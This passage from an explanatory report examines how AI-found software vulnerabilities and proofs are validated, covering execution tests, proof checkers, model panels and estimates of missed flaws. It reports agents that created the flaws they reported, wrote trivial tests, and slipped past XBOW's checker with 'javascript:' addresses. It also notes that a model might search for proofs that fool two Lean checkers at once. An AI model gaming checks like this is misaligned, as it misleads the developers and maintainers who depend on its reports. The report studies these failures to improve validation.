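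By the time of the talk, XBOW had used these checks to report 174 vulnerabilities in publicly available software, and 22 of them had received CVE identifiers. Despite the talk's title, Dolan-Gavitt gives no measured false positive rate, and he says some of the fully automated checks let through somewhat more false positives than others.

### OpenAnt's results

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) reports how many findings passed an execution test. Korda and Evron tried a system from the security company Knostic on eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and WordPress. A Claude model flagged 376 possible vulnerabilities. The model then took the role of a remote attacker with no special access and looked for ways to exploit them, and 190 remained after this step.

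For each of the 190, another Claude model wrote an exploit script and set up a container, an isolated environment for running it. Each run could last up to two minutes. If the script or the container crashed, the model could revise them up to three times.

| What happened in the test | Findings (of 190) |
|---|---|
| The attack worked | 144 (76%) |
| The attack did not work | 13 (7%) |
| The result was unclear | 24 (13%) |
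| The script or container kept failing | 8 (4%) |
| The test was blocked | 1 (under 1%) |

The tests did not confirm 46 findings, but 33 of those could still be real because their tests gave no clear result. The tests reproduced 16 of 18 flaws involving access to files, but only 2 of 6 that would let an attacker exhaust a server's resources. Flaws that depend on precise timing or on several services working together are hard to recreate in a container.

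Korda and Evron describe the 144 successes as a lower bound on how many of the 190 findings were correct, which is true only if the tests were sound. XBOW's developers write the code that decides whether an attack worked, whereas in OpenAnt a model writes a new script for each finding, and that script reports whether the attack worked. If the model mistakenly sets up an application differently from how people normally install it, the attack could work in the test even though it would fail on any real installation.

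OpenAnt also deletes the script and the container after each run, so a reviewer can't repeat the test that produced the verdict. If it kept them, as Cloudflare keeps its tests, people could audit a sample of the successes.

### How a test can confirm a false finding

Testing an untouched copy of the source code catches agents that create the flaws they report, as some of Cloudflare's did. Other agents at Cloudflare wrote tests that proved something trivial, such as that exec(), a function for executing code, executes code.

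In Agarwal's campaign on the wolfSSL encryption library, a test seemed to show that the library leaked secret information, but it had detected its own calculation of a nonce, a number meant to be used only once in encryption. Agarwal then added a rule that tests must measure the target's behaviour and not their own side effects. In a simpler example from Dolan-Gavitt, an agent made a quoting mistake in a command and read the password file on its own machine instead of the server's.

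Rerunning the wolfSSL test after a fix would probably have exposed the mistake, because the test would have kept detecting its own calculation no matter how the library changed. The same check would not expose the trivial exec() test, because a patch that removed the call to exec() would make that test go from failing to passing, as Cloudflare requires.

Agents also fooled XBOW's checking code. The check for scripts in another user's browser originally accepted any kind of address, so an agent submitted one beginning with "javascript:", which tells the browser to run a script directly. The pop-up appeared without any flaw in the target site. Agents got past this check in two other ways before the developers closed its gaps. Planted strings are more robust because an agent is very unlikely to guess one.

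Even a sound test establishes only what the software does, not whether that behaviour is a vulnerability. Many home storage applications deliberately let users read any file on the server, so an agent that retrieves a planted string from one has only used an intended feature. Of OSS-Scanner's 45 reports to curl, 36 described ordinary bugs with no significant security consequence. Tests could have reproduced many of these bugs without revealing that they didn't matter for security.

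Someone still has to decide whether the behaviour a test demonstrates gives an attacker anything they shouldn't have. In Cloudflare's pipeline, one model writes the threat model and another instance tries to disprove it. If both misjudge what an attacker can control, they may accept a false finding that comes with a working test. Dolan-Gavitt says that flaws in an application's own rules, such as who may see which record, are especially hard to check automatically. XBOW checks for some of these flaws by having a person plant secret strings that a particular user should not be able to see.

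### When there is nothing to run

The standard for the C++ programming language is a document, so a claim that it contains a mistake cannot be tested directly by running code. Agarwal used the same kind of pipeline to look for such mistakes, and the final check was whether the standard's committee accepted the claim.

The campaign produced about 23 candidates and confirmed about 20, all but one of them editorial. The committee accepted a fix for one defect into its working draft, and the standard's editors merged five sets of editorial changes. Agarwal doesn't say how many of the roughly 20 findings these changes cover, so "confirmed" may sometimes mean only that the pipeline accepted the finding.

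In one case, several agents from the same family agreed that a passage was defective. The committee had written it that way on purpose, but the explanation appeared only in a list of changes between two versions of a committee paper, so an agent could not have learned this from the standard. The pipeline eventually rejected this candidate defect, along with three other false ones.

The committee decides what the standard should say, so its acceptance of a report is strong evidence. But acceptance is slow and depends on experts having time to read the reports, and developers started using validators because experts were short of time.

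Agarwal also found a partial substitute for a test, which was to compare compilers. The agents wrote 587 small test programs and ran them through widely used C++ compilers, which led to three reports of compiler bugs. If the compilers disagree about a program, one of them may have a bug or the standard may be unclear, and someone must still read the standard to find out which. Compilers that agree could share a misreading, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared faults.

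### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a stricter test than most fields. People or models can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and its core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the previous ones.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean would have rejected a formal version of the faulty argument, because a step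 with the wrong sign doesn't follow.

The kernel can't determine whether the formal theorem is the one its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Xena gives a faulty version that uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the faulty version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

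A misstatement does more harm when it turns a hard theorem into an easier true one, because the proof will then pass. An agent can also correctly disprove a statement that nobody meant to make. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Karttunen and Adamczewski, 2026) discusses an AI system's supposed disproof of a conjecture about whole-number sequences. Karttunen found that the system had confused one sequence with another. Adamczewski agreed that people should check such results by hand, since the systems only try to prove the formal statement they receive.

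A paper's Lean code sometimes proves less than the paper claims. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that Lean had checked its main theorem.

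Checking the statement is usually easy for someone who knows Lean, but it can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones carefully. The author considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, and therefore impossible to prove.

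A proof checker can also have bugs. On July 25, 2026, someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about number sequences. Both Lean's kernel and a separate checker, Nanoda, accepted it, according to the security site Openwall (2026). Three days later a user traced the problem to a bug in the kernel, and Lean (2026) released a fix the same day.

Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but according to the release notes, one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in Nanoda. Two checkers with different bugs therefore protect well against accidental mistakes, but less well against a model that searches for something both will accept. The same could happen with two validators if a discovery model keeps revising its reports until they pass.

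### When a test is worth its cost

A pipeline that can't test every candidate might test only those on which its models disagree, but this misses false claims that all the models accept. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) compared this approach with checking every accepted claim. Three small open models judged short factual claims, half of them true and half made false by changing a number or a name. The same models then rejudged the claims selected for further checking, this time with a trusted reference text.

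The table shows the results for the claims with changed numbers.

| Claims checked against a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Those on which the models disagreed | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Those that the majority accepted | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking the accepted claims took only 34 more calls than checking the disagreements, and it caught the false claims that all three models had accepted. For claims with changed names, it reduced false acceptances from 11.9% to zero with 62.1% fewer calls than checking everything. The models' mistaken acceptances were correlated, at 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. This method did not recheck rejected claims, so every true claim that the majority rejected stayed rejected.

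These checks were unusually easy because the references directly contradicted the altered claims. Zhou and Lin ran a harder test on scientific claims, using a simple search that often retrieved the wrong evidence. With one retrieved sentence per claim, false acceptances still fell from 21.1% to 1.6%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to 29.5%.

Evidence can also mislead a judge. Giving the models a reference for every claim raised their false acceptance of self-contradictory claims from 1.3% to 13.8%. The models may have compared each claim with its reference and overlooked the contradiction within the claim.

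Whoever builds a pipeline must also decide how much weight to give a test result. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models vote on whether each of 3,241 programs was correct, then replaced one model's vote with the result of a partial test, which used 20% of the checks that defined a correct program.

One vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split 4–3, which happened for 16.2% of the programs. Replacing a randomly chosen vote raised accuracy on those programs by 11.2 percentage points. In one example, the panel voted 4–3 against a correct formula for counting numbers that start or end with 1. One of the models had derived the formula incorrectly. The program passed the test, and the extra vote reversed the verdict.

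| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Panel of seven models | 82.44% |
| Panel, with the test replacing a random vote | 84.26% |
| Panel, with the test replacing a majority vote when the split is 4–3 | 85.62% |
| Best single model | 87.16% |
| Test alone | 87.60% |

Using the test alone was more accurate than letting it vote with the panel, because 370 of the panel's 569 errors occurred where the vote was not close, and the panel outvoted the test on those programs. Running the test only on close votes also made no sense as a way to save time, since each test took 49 milliseconds and each model's judgement took 5.72 seconds.

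This test used part of the full set of checks, so it could miss a faulty program but could never reject one that the full set would pass. A security test lacks this advantage because an exploit script can fail even when the flaw is real.

A test's errors can also coincide with the models' errors. On Shu's main benchmarks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, slightly higher than the 0.28 between different models. Both the test and the panel did worse on programs that split the vote. On a set of recent programming problems, the correlation between the test's errors and the models' errors was −0.04, compared with 0.26 between models. On the main benchmarks, adding the test made the panel more accurate but barely changed its number of effective votes, so that number may not reflect a test's value.

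Testing a security finding may cost little more than another review by a model. OpenAnt's evaluation cost $1,461, of which 72.9% went on deciding which code an attacker could reach. The remaining $396 covered detection, attacker simulation and testing, so the 190 tested findings cost at most about $2 each to test, on average. Tests that need a realistic copy of a large service could cost much more.

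When tests are expensive, the results from Zhou and Lin support testing only the candidates that the validator accepts. Suppose 150 of 1,000 candidates are real flaws, and the validator accepts 80% of the real ones and 42% of the wrong ones because it shares some of the discovery model's mistakes. It passes 120 real and 357 wrong candidates, a precision of about 25%. If a test then confirms 75% of the real ones and 5% of the wrong ones, 90 real and about 18 wrong candidates remain, and precision rises to about 83%. The pipeline runs 477 tests instead of 1,000, but it will lose the 30 real flaws that the test doesn't confirm unless it sends them to a person.

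## Real findings that are missed or wrongly rejected

A pipeline loses a real flaw either because the discovery model never reports it or because the validator rejects the report. A second model that only validates can't recover a flaw that nobody reported. Its limit follows from how recall breaks down:

recall = share of real flaws that the discovery model reports × true acceptance rate

In the example at the start, recall was 50% × 80%, or 40%, and a perfect validator would have raised it only to 50%.

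A discovery model can miss most of the flaws in a file even when everything it reports is correct. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files containing known numbers of vulnerabilities. In C files, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each file had one and 39% when each had nine. Nearly all the flaws it reported were real, so a validator would have had almost nothing to correct. The paper attributes the drop to a tendency to stop after finding a few problems.

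### Three models on the same code

In November 2026, the security company Echo published a comparison of three discovery models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model searched the same three open-source projects once, using the same harness, and together they raised 446 potential findings. Echo then removed repeated reports, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives, which left 121 distinct issues (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*).

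| Found by | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | 83% |
| Two models | 20 | 17% |
| All three models | 1 | 1% |

Echo has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a product that searches code with several models. It promotes that product in the announcement, which appears in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). Outsiders can't repeat the searches because Echo hasn't named the projects while it is still disclosing the flaws to their maintainers. It describes them only as two libraries from Maven, a repository for Java software, and one package from npm, the JavaScript equivalent. Another vendor, Contrast Security, reported that AI security tools agreed on just 5% of findings (Markovic, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, 2026).

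Some of the 121 issues are probably not real. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that Echo tried to exploit the 55 issues the models rated high or critical. The severe rating held in 31 cases, the exploit worked but did much less damage than claimed in 11, and the exploit failed in 13. GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits for all three models' findings, although Echo considered it the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 may therefore be real flaws for which GLM-5.3 wrote a bad exploit.

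An input of just 512 bytes can shut down a service that uses the npm package, because the package mishandles an error in one place. Only Mythos reported this flaw. Echo's researcher told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and that GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack.

Each model ran only once per project, so some of the differences may be chance. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), five configurations of Claude models searched ten small JavaScript programs five times each. Of the 158 findings that the company Snyk's own scanner also reports, 134 appeared in all five of a configuration's runs. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run. A second run of Mythos might also have produced a noticeably different list.

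One model can consistently miss a flaw that another finds. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Claude Opus 4.6 found a known flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it in all three.

### Different discoveries, similar judgements

Echo's low overlap can be consistent with the evidence that models make correlated errors. Overlap in discoveries depends largely on where each model looks, while a validator judges a claim that another model gives it.

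Suppose some code contains 100 real flaws, and two models would each recognise any of them on sight. Each model searches a random fifth of the code and finds about 20 flaws. On average, they have only 4 flaws in common, out of 36 distinct flaws found. Yet if they checked each other's reports, each would confirm all of the other's findings. They would also agree on a false report if they shared the misunderstanding behind it, even if only one of them had searched that code.

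The three models in Echo may have shared some misjudgements. All three flagged eight of the original findings, but only one of the eight survived filtering. Eight cases are too few to establish a rate, and Echo doesn't say why it removed each of the other seven.

Tal and colleagues give a clearer example. One of their test programs builds a database query from a user's input, which normally lets an attacker inject commands. Here, though, the function that receives the query only prints it and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. All 25 runs still reported an injection flaw. The same configurations were very inconsistent in what else they reported, so models can search inconsistently and still make the same misjudgement every time. All the models were Claude models, so the example doesn't show whether another model family would have made the mistake.

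In another program, all 25 runs reported a database flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, and the researchers think this flaw is probably real. Agreement between all the runs would not have been enough to distinguish the two reports.

### Estimating what all three models missed

Echo's counts allow a rough estimate of how many issues none of the models found. Ecologists use the overlap between a survey's samples to estimate how many species it missed. Software engineers have used this method since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's list of defects as a separate sample, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). Less overlap between the lists suggests that more defects remain.

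A standard formula for this is Chao2:

estimated total = D + ((m − 1) ÷ m) × Q1² ÷ (2 × Q2)

Here D is the number of distinct issues found, m is the number of searches, Q1 is the number of issues found by exactly one search, and Q2 is the number found by exactly two. For Echo's study:

121 + (2 ÷ 3) × 100² ÷ (2 × 20) ≈ 288

The three models would then have missed about 167 issues and found 42% of the total.

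To see why the formula works in a simple case, suppose there are N issues and each of the three models independently has the same probability p of finding each one. On average, all three models miss N(1 − p)³ issues, exactly one model finds 3Np(1 − p)², and exactly two find 3Np²(1 − p). Squaring the average number found by exactly one model and dividing by three times the average number found by exactly two gives N(1 − p)³, the average number that all three missed. This is the same as the Chao2 correction for three searches.

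Echo's counts fit this simple case well. They imply that each model had a one in six chance of finding any given issue, which predicts that all three would find about 1.3 issues in common, and they found one. But the good fit doesn't confirm the estimated total, because issues that no model could find wouldn't affect the counts. The estimate's 95% interval, which accounts only for random variation, is about 213 to 423.

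Dependence between the models can make the estimate too high or too low. If some issues are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, the models will find the same ones more often than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that this variation makes the classical methods undercount. For the same reason, *STADS* (2018), which applies Chao2 to software testing, describes the result as a lower bound.

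If the models specialise, they will share fewer findings and the estimate will be too high. In an extreme case, three models could each search a different third of the code and find every flaw in it. They would share no findings, so Q2 would be zero and the formula would give no finite total, although nothing was left to find. The models may well specialise, since SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that different models found different classes of vulnerability.

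False findings and matching mistakes also affect the estimate. If the 13 issues that Echo couldn't exploit were all false and each came from a single model, removing them would lower the estimate from 288 to about 234. If Echo had mistakenly counted five shared issues as ten separate ones, the correct estimate would be about 224. *Richness estimation with species identity error* (2020) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where mistaking one species for another makes Chao2 inaccurate.

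Three searches are also fewer than the minimum of four inspectors that *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives for suitable estimates.

A developer can't detect these problems from the estimate itself. Theodoro used a related method to count AI agents' actions that were missing from several incomplete logs. In simulations where the method's assumptions held, its 95% intervals contained the true count about 95% of the time. When the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that one record could not show, the intervals contained the true count only 19% of the time, yet they were barely wider. The figure of 288 therefore suggests that the models missed many issues, but it isn't a reliable count of them.

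### A real flaw that every reviewer rejected

Agarwal's agents wrongly rejected a flaw in the lcms2 colour-management library. It was an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space that holds it. The agents recommended against reporting it because the smallest file known to trigger it was 174 megabytes, and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver such a file.

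The human operator overruled them and asked another agent to look for a way to make the flaw exploitable. The agent searched through possible values for the dimensions used in the calculation and found a trigger of 4.8 kilobytes, about 36,000 times smaller. The finding became CVE-2026-41254, a published vulnerability of medium severity.

The reviewers mistakenly treated the smallest trigger they knew of as the smallest possible one. An agent trying to refute a claim has little reason to look for a smaller trigger, because finding one would defeat its argument. The first two stages of Agarwal's protocol already include agents that argue for each candidate, but evidently that wasn't enough here. The new agent had a specific search to carry out, which may have mattered more than its instruction to support the claim.

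A wrong rejection can also affect later searches. After each wave of candidates, Agarwal tells the discovery agents which ones the pipeline rejected and why, so that they can avoid similar mistakes. If reviewers wrongly decide that a certain kind of overflow is impractical to trigger, the discovery agents may stop reporting overflows of that kind. Those flaws would never reach a validator, so an audit of rejected candidates would not find them.

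Models sometimes disagree about whether a candidate is a flaw at all. In Echo's study, GLM-5.3 rated one issue in the npm package critical and Mythos rated it high, but GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo's validation rated it low. If Mythos had found the issue and GPT-5.6 Sol had checked it, the pipeline would have discarded it. That would be a wrong rejection only if the developer wants to hear about low-severity flaws.

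### Checking in both directions

A pipeline can miss fewer real findings, and wrongly reject fewer, by having two models search the code separately and then check each other's findings. This is compatible with Cloudflare's rule that validators may not file findings, as long as each model searches and validates in separate sessions. An agent can then re-examine the rejected findings, with instructions to make the best case that they are real.

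This example extends the earlier one, with 30 real flaws in the code. Each model reports 100 candidates, of which 15 are real. Ten candidates appear on both lists, five of them real, and the pipeline accepts all ten without further review. When checking the rest, each model accepts 80% of the other's real candidates and 20% of its wrong ones. A second look at the rejected candidates recovers half of the real ones, but also 5% of the wrong ones.

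| Arrangement | Searches | Reviews | Real candidates kept | Wrong candidates kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model searches, the other checks | 1 | 100 | 12 | 17 | 40% |
| Both search and check each other | 2 | 180 | 21 | 37 | 70% |
| Both search and check, with a second look at all rejections | 2 | 312 | 23 | 43 | 77% |

The second search finds nine more real flaws and takes 80 more reviews. The second look at rejected candidates then takes 132 reviews to recover two more. These results depend on the assumed rates, but a second look will often be inefficient because most rejected candidates are wrong. Both changes also send more wrong candidates to people, unless an execution test removes them first.

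The cost of searching with a second model depends heavily on which model is added. Cloudflare spends almost all of its computing budget on searching for problems, so adding an equally expensive model could nearly double the bill. In Echo's study, GLM-5.3 cost about $22 to run, GPT-5.6 Sol $30 and Mythos $303. Adding GLM-5.3 to a Mythos pipeline would have raised the search cost by only about 7%, and GLM-5.3 found validated issues that Mythos had missed.

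With three models, the number of reviews grows faster. If each of Echo's models had judged all of the 121 issues it hadn't reported itself, that would have taken 220 reviews, two for each issue found by one model and one for each found by two. In practice the models would have to judge many more candidates, because the 121 are what remained after filtering. The pipeline could then re-examine only the issues on which the two reviewers disagreed and those that both rejected.

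Agents in Agarwal's design already spend much of their reviewing arguing for candidates. If 171 candidates entered stage A and 63% were rejected there, the first two stages would need about 830 agent reviews, and the agent would argue for the candidate in about 300 of them. Agarwal also proposes a "resurrection agent" that would start fresh after every unanimous rejection and try to confirm the finding, but has not tested it.

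A developer could reduce the extra work by rechecking only rejections that depend on something the validator failed to find, such as a practical trigger or a caller that passes unchecked input. The lcms2 rejection was one of these. If the validator rejected a finding because the reported function doesn't exist, there is no need to recheck it, since ordinary code can confirm that the function is missing.

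### Why Cloudflare claims no recall figure

Cloudflare considers any recall figure speculative, because nobody has a labelled set of every real bug in a codebase. Auditing rejected candidates or planting flaws in the code can't show how many natural flaws the discovery model never reported.

Benchmarks can measure recall only for flaws that are already known. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how well models find flaws that let one user access another user's data by changing an identifier. Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7 both had a precision of 80.0%, so precision alone would not have shown that Mythos found 13.9% of the known flaws and Opus 4.7 found 23.5%.

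Even these figures depend on how complete the list of known flaws is. All 25 of Tal and colleagues' runs reported the probable database flaw, but it was not on their reference list, so the scoring counted it as an extra finding. Leaving a real flaw off the list makes a model's precision look lower than it is if the model reports the flaw, and makes its recall look higher if it doesn't.

Cloudflare tracks whether repeated runs keep finding new bugs, which they do, and whether they cover more combinations of code area and attack class, instead of measuring recall. An agent creates new tasks for combinations that have received little attention, and continues until these tasks stop producing findings. If a hunting agent finishes without finding anything, the harness runs the task again, because a suspiciously fast finish is more often caused by a crash in software the hunt needed than by clean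 code.

When repeated runs of a model stop finding new flaws, the code may have none left, or the model may have found all the ones it can. Running a different model on the same code can help distinguish these cases. Cloudflare reports that each model it tries finds a different share of the bugs, so a search that looks complete with one model may have missed some.
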